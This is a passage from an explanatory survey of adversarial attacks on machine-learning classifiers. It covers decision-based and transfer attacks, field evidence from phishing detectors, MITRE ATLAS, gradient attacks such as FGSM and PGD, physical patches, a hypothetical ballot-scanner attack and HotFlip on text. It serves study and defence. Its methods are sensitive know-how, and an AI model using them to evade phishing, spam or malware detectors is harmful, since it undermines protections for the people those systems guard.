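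4. The attacker repeats this until the image looks like the cat to a person but still gets the label "dog".

This is roughly the Boundary Attack, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as the first decision-based method. The later HopSkipJumpAttack uses queries more efficiently. At the boundary, the attacker sends a batch of slightly altered images and records which ones keep the wrong label. The attacker then reverses the sign of the alterations that lose the wrong label and averages all of them to estimate the direction that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the wrong-label side. The attacker takes a larger step in that direction and then searches back to the boundary as before.

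A score-based attacker usually starts with the original image and changes it until the label flips. A decision-based attacker starts with an image the model already misclassifies and uses queries to shrink the perturbation. If a decision-based attack runs out of queries, the image may fool the model but look wrong to a person.

Attacks are much harder when the model returns only labels. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only targeted attack succeeds 20% of the time with a limit of 10,000 queries, while targeted attackers who see all the scores almost always succeed within the same limit. NIST cites a single paper, on attacks that use Bayesian optimisation, for its figure of under 1,000 queries. That figure is fair for easier tasks, since many attacks succeed in fewer than 100 queries when the attacker sees all the scores and any wrong label will do. It should not be used to judge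 the risk to a system that returns only labels.

### Attacks prepared on another model

A transfer attack may need no queries before the final attempt. The attacker downloads a surrogate model trained for a similar task, or trains one. Because all the surrogate's gradients are available, the attacker can use white-box methods to create an adversarial example on it, then send that example to the target. In a variant that Papernot and colleagues developed, the attacker first queries the target and trains the surrogate to imitate its outputs.

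Adversarial examples built on a surrogate model can also fool the target, even though the target has different parameters and often a different architecture. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers which found that models trained for the same task learn decision boundaries that partly coincide. They also cite work by Demontis and colleagues that identifies the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as two main influences on transfer.

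An attack can also fit the surrogate too closely, exploiting quirks that the target does not share. Most improvements to transfer attacks try to prevent this. Some attackers optimise against several surrogates at once, so that the perturbation does not depend on one model. Some apply random transformations to the image at each step, so that it does not depend on one arrangement of pixels. Others smooth the gradient over successive steps. Others try to disrupt the surrogate's intermediate layers, on the theory that different models represent images similarly before they assign a label.

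### Comparing black-box attacks on equal terms

"Black-box" still covers attackers with very different resources, so Suya and colleagues classify them on four axes:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt;
- whether the target returns only a label, scores for the top few classes, or scores for every class;
- how far the attacker's own data overlap with the kind of data that trained the target (not at all, partly or completely);
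- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

The type of answer matters only if the attacker can query, so the axes produce 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. These include every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that resemble the target's only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic situation, because anyone can collect images from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private training data. Only one attack was designed for targets that return the top few scores, although many commercial services work that way.

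They adapted the Square Attack to a target that returns only its highest score, to test whether existing methods would work in that setting. The adapted attack clearly beat the one existing attack for this setting, but it usually did worse than SignFlip, which uses the label and ignores the score. An attacker who sees a score can always ignore it, so the extra information cannot make the task harder. The result therefore reflects immature methods and is not evidence that publishing only the top score is safer than publishing only the label.

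In another experiment, Suya and colleagues re-examined a published result in which an attack called ODS-RGF outperformed the Square Attack. Only ODS-RGF had access to surrogate models, of which it used four. They built a simple hybrid that first tried adversarial examples prepared on the same surrogates against the target, then ran the ordinary Square Attack only on the images for which transfer failed. The hybrid needed an average of 117 queries, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF and 2,317 for the Square Attack without surrogates. ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time, and the other two always succeeded. Most of ODS-RGF's advantage came from having surrogates, and it used them much less efficiently than the hybrid did.

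Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of optimisation steps, often ten for untargeted attacks, which can hide how well an attack performs when run for longer. When Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 30 minutes per batch of images instead, the success rate of one attack, MIDI-FGSM, rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than another attack, SMI-FGSM, after the same number of steps, but better in the same amount of time because each of its steps took about half as long.

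Running a transfer attack for more steps does not always help, and an attacker who cannot query the target has no good way to tell when to stop. The adversarial examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, long before they reliably fooled the target. Against one target that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels), success peaked after about ten steps even though the loss on the surrogates kept rising. A transfer attack's success rate may therefore depend on a stopping point that a real attacker would have to guess. All these experiments used image classifiers, and Suya and colleagues call several of them preliminary.

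### What attackers do in practice

Even the most restricted of these settings assumes that the attacker is dealing with a model, but Apruzzese and colleagues point out that real attackers face a system in which the model is one component. They call a system open if its code is public, and closed if people can use it but not inspect it. They add "invisible" systems, whose ordinary users may not know whether, when or why the system reacted to them.

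Facebook's spam detection is their main example. It has several layers, some of which don't use machine learning. The outermost layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Decisions draw on several layers and may be delayed. A spammer whose post disappears hours later cannot tell which change to the post was responsible, so the search procedures above get little useful feedback.

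Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples among real web pages. A security company gave them pages that its phishing detector had been unsure about. The detector uses deep learning to judge a page by its appearance and refers uncertain cases to human analysts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, 100 of 4,600 uncertain samples were adversarial, and the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. None of the pages showed signs of an optimisation-based attack.

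The figures do not mean that about 2% of uncertain pages are adversarial. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues report 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers examined only a small subset of the rest.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reprint the counts of tactics used on the 100 pages in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* The most common tactic, changing the style of the company's name, appeared on 25 pages. A blurry logo appeared on 23, cropping on 20 and masking on 3. The counts for all the tactics add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Two researchers inferred the tactics by looking at the pages, and nobody can confirm what the phishers intended or which change confused the detector.

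The way the company selected the pages also matters, because analysts saw only those on which the detector was uncertain. Biggio and Roli's point about confident mistakes applies here, because a capable attacker would push a page so far past the boundary that the detector would confidently pass it as harmless, and the analysts would never see it. The sample is therefore good evidence that crude tricks work, but weak evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved adversarial examples. Despite the title of their paper, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides when addressing whether real attackers compute gradients.

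Crude tricks have a price, though. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots of web pages to 470 people and asked which were phishing. People recognised the adversarial pages from the wild more often than ordinary phishing pages. A phisher has to fool the detector and then the victim, and a blurred logo that helps with the detector can give the page away to a person. (The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual.)

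Query counts also leave out much of the effort and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their own expertise in phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so using fewer queries may have taken a good deal of working time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

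### The case for testing the worst case

Biggio and Roli use the white-box case to estimate the most damage any attacker could do, and Vassilev and colleagues give the same reason for testing against it. Researchers who run these tests do not claim that white-box attackers are common. If a model withstands an attacker who knows everything about it, its owner does not have to worry about leaked parameters or a good surrogate. A model that is safe only because outsiders lack information can become unsafe as soon as they get it. For example, the hybrid Square Attack needed far fewer queries once the attacker had surrogates.

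A white-box test shows the most damage an attacker could do only if the attack used is close to the best possible one. Early tests on PDF malware detectors show that a badly chosen attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Full knowledge also has to include knowledge of any defence, which is why the NIST definition of white-box covers adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence.

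Apruzzese and colleagues accept that powerful attackers may use these methods in future, but they object to the money and computing time needed to defend against the worst case. A company may get more from a cheap defence that stops only poorly informed attackers, who are more common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders cannot see the gradients of such a system or query it, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. The paper concludes that expensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit there, and that blind, gradient-free changes are the more practical threat.

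An attacker without gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could follow the overall procedure of a gradient-based attack but choose candidate changes at random and keep the best. The attacker mainly uses the gradient to decide where to look first. White-box tests are better for judging whether a model is robust, but a company deciding which weakness to fix first can learn more from evidence about real attackers.

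### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a classification based on how attackers operate. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations for attacks on AI systems. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an operation, such as gathering information about the victim or gaining access to a model. A technique is a way of achieving that goal. Case studies show how attackers or researchers have combined techniques.

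The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, which added techniques for attacking AI agents. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, released in November 2025, and mentions version 5.4.0, from February 2026. Cunningham and Dotter announced further additions in May 2026.

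In Biggio and Roli's scheme, the analyst fixes the attacker's knowledge at the start. In ATLAS, gaining access to a model is one stage of the attack, so the attacker's level of knowledge can change along the way. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues take from ATLAS, researchers attacked the email protection of the security company Proofpoint as outsiders. They trained a copy of its model, which they could inspect freely, and used what they learned to get past the real system.

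That case was a demonstration, as were the ATLAS cases of evading malware detectors that Vassilev and colleagues list. None of them led to attacks in the wild. Since version 5.0.0 of ATLAS, MITRE has rated each technique's maturity by the evidence for its use. A technique that has worked in a research or academic setting is rated "feasible", and "demonstrated" is a separate rating.

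## How attacks on image classifiers are classified

Surveys sort attacks on image classifiers largely by how far the attacker moves the pixel values and how many of them the attacker changes. An attacker with full access to the classifier can use the gradient to decide which way to move each value, but still has to choose how far to move the values and how many to change.

### Smallest change or largest error

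In the smallest-change formulation, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation η that makes the classifier *f* wrong about an image *x* with correct label *y*:

minimise ‖η‖ subject to *f*(*x* + η) ≠ *y*.

In the fixed-budget formulation, the attacker may use any perturbation up to a limit ε and looks for the one that gives the highest loss:

maximise *L*(θ, *x* + η, *y*) subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

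The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The altered values must stay within the range of a valid image. A targeted attacker either requires *f*(*x* + η) to equal a chosen label *t* or minimises the loss for *t*.

Xu and colleagues derive a measure of robustness from each formulation. One is the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, which is larger for a more robust model. The other is the average loss on the worst example within the budget, which is lower for a more robust model.

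*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls the two families "MinNorm" and "FixedBudget". Researchers usually report a success rate at one budget for fixed-budget attacks and a median perturbation size for smallest-change attacks, which makes the two hard to compare. But they can convert one kind of result into the other. Once they have found the smallest change for every image, they can count how many fall within any given budget. They can also run a fixed-budget attack at smaller and smaller budgets until it fails. When Cinà and colleagues did this with APGD, a fixed-budget attack, it matched or beat most smallest-change attacks.

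The formulation therefore says more about the attacker's aim, a barely altered image or a confident mistake, than about the tool.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most of the literature uses three norms to measure how much an attack changes an image. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered values, though it is not strictly a norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

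A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A common budget is 8/255, or eight of the steps between the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary digital image. If every value moves by that amount, the ℓ2 size is √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74. Here is how that change compares with moving a single value from one end of the scale to the other:

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
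|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One value moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the faint change to the whole image but not the change to a single value, which is about 32 times the budget. An ℓ0 budget of ten values allows only the single-value change. Readers can't interpret a claim that a model is robust "at ε = 0.5" unless they know the norm. Some researchers also use the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which is 96.4 for the faint change and 1 for the single-value change.

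Attacks under ℓ0 can be effective on small images. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which changing one pixel (up to three values) fooled a network on 63.5% of test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 photographs.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the best-known fixed-budget attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Its derivation takes three steps:

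1. For a small perturbation, the loss is roughly linear: *L*(*x* + η) ≈ *L*(*x*) + Σ *gᵢ*ηᵢ, where *gᵢ* is the gradient for value *i*.
2. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each ηᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, whatever the others are. The attacker can therefore maximise each term of the sum separately.
3. The term *gᵢ*ηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive gradient and −ε for a negative one. This gives η = ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)).

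The best perturbation depends on which norm is limited. With an ℓ2 limit of ε, the best perturbation under the same linear approximation is the gradient scaled to length ε, so values with large gradients change more than others. With an ℓ0 limit, the attacker would change only the few values that matter most.

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose it gives a 32×32 image a score by multiplying each of the 3,072 values by a weight and adding up the results, and it answers "cat" if the score is positive. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight. The score falls by

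3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the attacker instead picked the signs at random, most of the effects would cancel. The average shift would be zero, and its typical size would be √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. Both changes have the same size in all three norms, but the one with deliberately chosen signs moves the score about 55 times as far. Changing a single value by 1 would shift the score by only 0.01.

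Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the shift is the budget times the average size of a weight times the number of values. A 224×224 image has 150,528 values, so with weights of the same size the shift would be about 47, even though no single value has moved any further. With random signs, the shift would be about 0.12.

The two formulations lead to different attacks on the same classifier. If a cat picture scores 0.5, a fixed-budget attacker uses the full budget of 8/255 and lowers the score to −0.46. A smallest-change attacker stops when the score reaches zero, which takes a change of 0.016 per value, or about 4/255.

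For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation under ℓ∞. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A perturbation of this size would be very visible in a photograph, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

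Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. This explanation is less well supported than the attack's effectiveness. Many networks divide the space of images into regions and compute a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an original image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses significantly more regions than a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That may be a little strong, since a network can stay nearly linear across many regions if the slope changes little from one to the next. Even so, a gradient computed at the original image can be inaccurate by the end of a large step.

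### Taking many small steps

An experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, cited by Akhtar and Mian, suggests that a single step wastes much of the budget on large photographs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate under FGSM was between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, so multiplying the budget by sixteen gained the attacker very little.

Kurakin and colleagues turned FGSM into the basic iterative method by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

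*x*ₖ₊₁ = Clip(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₖ, *y*))).

Here α is the step size, and "Clip" means that the attacker moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. Their rule gives ten steps for a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255. The extra steps let the attacker reverse direction on some values when the gradient changes sign.

This is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimisation method. In the version that Madry and colleagues popularised, the attacker starts from a random point within the budget. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, usually under ℓ∞. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it exceeds that length, instead of clipping each value.

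### Attacks that look for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues used the smallest-change formulation in the work that drew attention to adversarial examples in deep networks. A requirement such as "the label must be *t*" is awkward for an optimiser because a label changes abruptly. They replaced it with a loss, and minimised

*c*‖η‖₂² + *L*(θ, *x* + η, *t*)

for different values of *c*, which sets the balance between a small change and a confident error. Surveys call this the L-BFGS attack, after the optimisation algorithm.

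Carlini and Wagner kept this approach but chose a different loss. Their attack works on the scores *Z* that a network computes for each class before it converts them to probabilities:

minimise ‖η‖₂² + *c* · max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ *Zᵢ* − *Zₜ*).

If the attacker wants the label "dog", and the network scores "cat" at 5 and "dog" at 3, the second term is 2*c*. It falls to zero as soon as "dog" has the highest score, and from then on the attacker only has to shrink the perturbation. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so an attack that uses it keeps raising the network's confidence in "dog", even when this requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner made versions of their attack for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

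DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses the distance from an image to the classifier's decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the ℓ2 distance is the absolute score divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is 0.5/0.554, or 0.90, in the cat example. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so the attacker replaces them with flat approximations near the current image, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats this until the label changes. The attack is untargeted and usually uses ℓ2, though there is also an ℓ∞ version.

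DeepFool's inventors wanted to measure robustness, so they divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averaged the results. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) remark in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that most people now treat DeepFool simply as an attack.

### One change for many images

All these methods produce a perturbation for one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also looked for universal perturbations, which work on most images. For a share δ of images chosen in advance, a universal perturbation has to satisfy

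Pr[*f*(*x* + η) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≥ δ and ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current η fails to change an image's label, the attacker adds a DeepFool-style step to η that changes the label, then scales η back to the budget. The attack has a fixed budget, under ℓ2 or ℓ∞, but uses a smallest-change method to find each step.

Such perturbations, with a norm of about 4% of a typical image's norm, changed the labels that well-known ImageNet classifiers gave to around 80% of images. About 2,000 training images were enough to produce a perturbation that changed the labels of 50% of images. The formula for these rates counts any changed label, including one that the perturbation happens to correct. The same perturbation often worked on other networks too.

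### How surveys arrange the methods

The attacks so far can be laid out like this:

| Method | Formulation | Norm | Steps | Works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Smallest change | ℓ2 | Many | One image |
| FGSM | Fixed budget | ℓ∞ | One | One image |
| PGD | Fixed budget | Usually ℓ∞, also ℓ2 | Many | One image |
| Carlini-Wagner | Smallest change | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | Many | One image |
| DeepFool | Smallest change | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | Many | One image |
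| Universal perturbation | Fixed budget | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | Many | Most images |

Akhtar and Mian's 2018 table classifies twelve attack methods by norm, number of steps, the attacker's knowledge, whether the attack is targeted and whether the perturbation is universal. It has no column for how the attack is formulated, although researchers still find that distinction useful. For example, *VoteAlign* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, describes PGD by its perturbation budget, and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner by their search for small changes that cross a decision boundary.

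Some entries in the 2018 table are doubtful. It lists L-BFGS under ℓ∞, but the survey's equation for that attack minimises the ℓ2 norm. It also calls L-BFGS "one shot", though the attack requires solving a series of optimisation problems. It lists FGSM as a targeted attack, but the formula in the text only pushes an image away from its correct label.

The last column rates each attack's strength in asterisks, based on Akhtar and Mian's impression of the literature. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool get more asterisks than FGSM. Cinà and colleagues later measured strength directly by comparing 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes through the model. An attack scored 100% if it always matched the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found.

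On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the best versions of APGD, which is PGD with automatic step sizes, scored about 97.5%. FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool were among the five worst implementations, with 62.9%, 62.5% and 46.8%. Carlini-Wagner normally runs for much longer than the limit allowed, so its score is not a fair measure of what it could achieve in a longer run.

Results also depended on the implementation. Under ℓ1, one library's version of APGD scored 26%, while the original scored 90.9%. The library restarted the attack five times by default, which used up the permitted passes. An attack reported only as "APGD" may therefore be strong or weak.

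Akhtar and Mian also group attacks by vision task, starting with classification. The optimisation methods also work on other tasks, but what counts as an error changes. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and Metzen and colleagues found perturbations that removed the pedestrian labels from a road scene while leaving most other labels unchanged. An object detector makes many predictions for each image, so the attacker adds up the loss over all the candidate objects.

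The 2021 sequel by Akhtar and colleagues has further headings for tracking, face recognition and image captioning. One attack on captioning makes the system produce a sentence the attacker wrote in advance. The success rate for that task measures something very different from the success rate for changing a classifier's label.

### From files to physical objects

In a digital attack, the attacker sets the pixel values that the model receives, whereas in a physical attack, the attacker alters an object and a camera produces those values. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on attacking traffic signs, divides a physical attack into four stages: computing the perturbation, manufacturing it, capturing an image of it, and attacking the model with that image. Physical perturbations often have to be larger than digital ones, because changes in angle and lighting can destroy a faint pattern.

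Akhtar and colleagues distinguish physical attacks from real-world attacks, which target working systems and may be entirely digital. The stop-sign stickers were a physical attack but not a real-world one by this definition, because the researchers had trained the target classifier themselves.

In an early demonstration, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. Many still fooled the classifier, especially those made with FGSM. But an attack's success on a digital file is a poor predictor of its success on paper. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks on four classifiers, using 144,000 printed and scanned adversarial images of the bubbles that voters fill in on ballots. Attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ worked best on digital images, but after printing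 and scanning, those under ℓ1 or ℓ2 worked best, depending on the classifier.

An attacker can prepare for these distortions with a method called expectation over transformation. "Expectation" here is the mathematical term for an average. Instead of maximising the loss for one image, the attacker maximises the average loss over many transformed versions:

maximise the average of *L*(θ, *T*(*x* + η), *y*) over transformations *T*.

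Each *T* might combine a rotation with changes in distance and brightness. At every step, the attacker draws a batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves in the average direction. A pattern that works from only one angle adds little to the average, so the search favours patterns that work from most angles. The stop-sign attack used the same idea.

Athalye and colleagues applied the method to solid objects. They adjusted the surface texture of a virtual turtle until renderings of it fooled a classifier across different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, and then 3D-printed it. According to Xu and colleagues, the classifier recognised an unaltered turtle every time and failed on the adversarial one. The attack can be relied on only under the transformations the attacker included.

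### Patches

An adversarial patch is a conspicuous pattern that an attacker places in a scene, for example as a sticker next to an object. The attacker can set the pixels inside the patch to any value but does not change the rest of the image. To make one patch work in many scenes, the attacker averages the loss over different images, positions and sizes. This combines expectation over transformation with the idea of a universal perturbation.

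Norms describe patch attacks poorly. A 50×50 pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224×224 image, but any value inside it may change by as much as 1, far more than the usual ℓ∞ budgets allow. An ℓ0 budget fits better because it limits how much of the image changes, but it doesn't require the changed pixels to be adjacent. It would therefore also allow changes to 2,500 scattered pixels, which couldn't be printed as a sticker.

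Akhtar and colleagues point out that the usual definition of an attack, which limits the norm of the perturbation, excludes patches and attacks that replace the whole picture with a generated one. They offer a broader definition that allows any altered image for which people would still accept the original output as correct. This covers the missing cases but loses the main convenience of a norm, because no formula can decide which images people would accept.

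### Are real attackers bound to small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed the attacker receives a random image and may make only changes with a small norm. Many of the papers justified this assumption on security grounds, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers had to make their changes undetectable.

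Their main example is the stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss it can knock it down or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can obscure the number plate, which also prevents a person reviewing the photograph from reading the plate.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but the change is large under every norm because most pixels take on their neighbour's value.

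Gilmer and colleagues propose sorting attacks by what the attacker may do to the input:

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that people cannot detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
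| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to people | Walking past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Much of this ordering depends on who sees the input. Viewers of a pirated match are on the attacker's side and will tolerate cropping or a film of a television screen. A disguise meant to get past guards has to look natural, but it need not resemble the wearer's own face. The ordering also separates attackers who must start from a given input from those who can choose their own. Setting a perturbation budget assumes that the attacker starts from a given input.

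Gilmer and colleagues took a leading defence for handwritten digits, designed to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and altered only the background around each digit. The digits stayed readable, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a straight line at a random angle across the image. This took a median of six tries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the model. The defence had never claimed to stop such changes, so these results don't refute it, but someone running an image filter could learn very little from its score against ℓ∞ changes.

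They also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with the others about how much weight to give this. In a separate subsection, he argues that attackers care less about how many errors exist than about whether they can find them easily and repeat them. FGSM examples make up a tiny fraction of all possible images, but anyone with access to the model's gradient can produce them on demand.

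### The case for small norms

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which Goodfellow also co-wrote, defends research on small-norm perturbations without claiming that it is realistic. It calls the threat model "highly limited" and agrees that robustness within a norm bound does not imply robustness to real attackers. The threat model is useful because it is precise. Anyone can check whether a perturbation is within ε, so a claim of robustness can be proved wrong, which is much harder with a rule such as "looks natural".

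Carlini and colleagues add that a model which fails against small-norm changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. This holds if the realistic attacker can also make those small changes. For example, a pirate who may alter a video in any way that viewers will tolerate can also alter it imperceptibly. The claim is less clear for an attacker who uses stickers or a printer and cannot set each pixel exactly. The ballot experiment shows that scanning can change the ranking of attacks, so a physical attacker might not be able to exploit a weakness found in digital files.

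Some research on small changes is not about security. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. A deliberate search for the worst case might find the fault, which an engineer would want to know about even if there were no attackers.

The ballots may also be the kind of example that Gilmer and colleagues were looking for. Kamal and colleagues describe an attacker who has compromised a printing firm and adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside one candidate, so that a classifier reads it as filled. A voter who sees a mark may ask for another ballot, and the clean bubbles on the same page make the noise easier to spot.

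If the rival candidate expects to win by 50% to 48%, with 2% of voters leaving the race blank, the paper's formula implies that altering just under 4% of the ballots would erase the expected lead. This assumes that the noise always works and that officials discard ballots that seem to have two marks. The threat is hypothetical, because the classifiers were research models that no US election uses. But the attacker here has a strong reason to keep the change small, and the choice of norm affects whether the change survives printing.

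## How attacks on text models are classified

A photograph can have a perturbation budget of 8/255 because each pixel value is a number that an attacker can nudge up or down. Words offer nothing similar to nudge. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which attacks on text differ from attacks on images:

- Text is discrete. No word lies a tenth of the way from "good" to "great", so an attacker cannot keep shrinking a change, and the usual norms have nothing to measure.
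- Changes to text are visible. Readers notice a wrong letter, and a spelling checker may correct it before the classifier receives the text.
- A small edit can reverse the meaning. Deleting "not" from a review can turn a complaint into praise, whereas altering a few pixels does not turn a cat into another animal.

The definition of an adversarial example requires the original label to remain correct after the input is changed. A perturbation with a small norm more or less guarantees this for an image, but even a few edits can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attackers on text models therefore have to check the meaning separately, with automatic similarity scores or human readers.

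*Evasion Attacks* (2026) adds that language is highly sensitive to tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens. One wrong letter can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar fragments. Models also split text differently, and in *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why transfer attacks designed for images do not carry over to text.

### Why a gradient step lands between words

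A network converts text into vectors of numbers before computing with it. In a one-hot encoding, each character or word has a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. In a word embedding, each word has a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. An attacker with full access to the network can compute the gradient for these vectors and apply FGSM to them, but then has to turn the result back into text.

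Suppose an embedding has only two numbers per word, with "good" at (0.50, 0.80) and "bad" at (0.60, 0.40). The attacker follows the gradient by raising the first number and lowering the second. With a budget of 0.05, the step ends at (0.55, 0.75), which is not the vector of any word. The nearest word is still "good", so rounding to it undoes the attack. With a budget of 0.30, the step ends at (0.80, 0.50), where the nearest word is "bad". The classifier may well change its label, but that change is correct because the word's meaning has changed too.

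Opposites tend to lie close together in ordinary embeddings, because people use them in the same contexts. An embedding places tens of thousands of words as isolated points in a space of hundreds of dimensions, so a gradient step has almost no chance of landing exactly on one. One-hot vectors have the same problem, because a gradient step can produce a mixture such as 97% "d" and 3% "P", which is not a character.

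Some early attacks rounded the altered input to the nearest word. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, note that the first such attack, by Papernot and colleagues, preserved neither the meaning nor the grammar of the sentence.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to choose among real edits instead of taking a step along it. Replacing character *a* with character *b* changes the one-hot vector at that position by −1 in the place for *a* and +1 in the place for *b*, so the estimated change in the loss is the gradient for *b* minus the gradient for *a*. For example, if the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is 0.2 for "d" and 0.9 for "P", changing the word to "mooP" should raise the loss by about 0.7.

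A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character replacements. Testing each one would take 13,800 queries, but HotFlip estimates all their effects from one forward and one backward pass through the network. To combine several edits, the attacker uses a beam search, which keeps the most promising partly altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each and adds another edit.

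The estimate is crude because it assumes that the loss is nearly linear, but switching a character is a full jump from 0 to 1. It still worked well enough against a character-level classifier that sorts news into four topics. The "mooP" example comes from a sentence about Soweto's 100th birthday, where it moved the classifier from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts by changing at most 10% of the characters, even when an attack counted only if the classifier gave the wrong label at least 90% confidence.

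People see an inserted letter as one change, but in the one-hot encoding it moves every later letter of the word along a place, so HotFlip has to treat it as a series of replacements. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel causes the same mismatch between the encoding and what people see.

### Granularity, application and type of model

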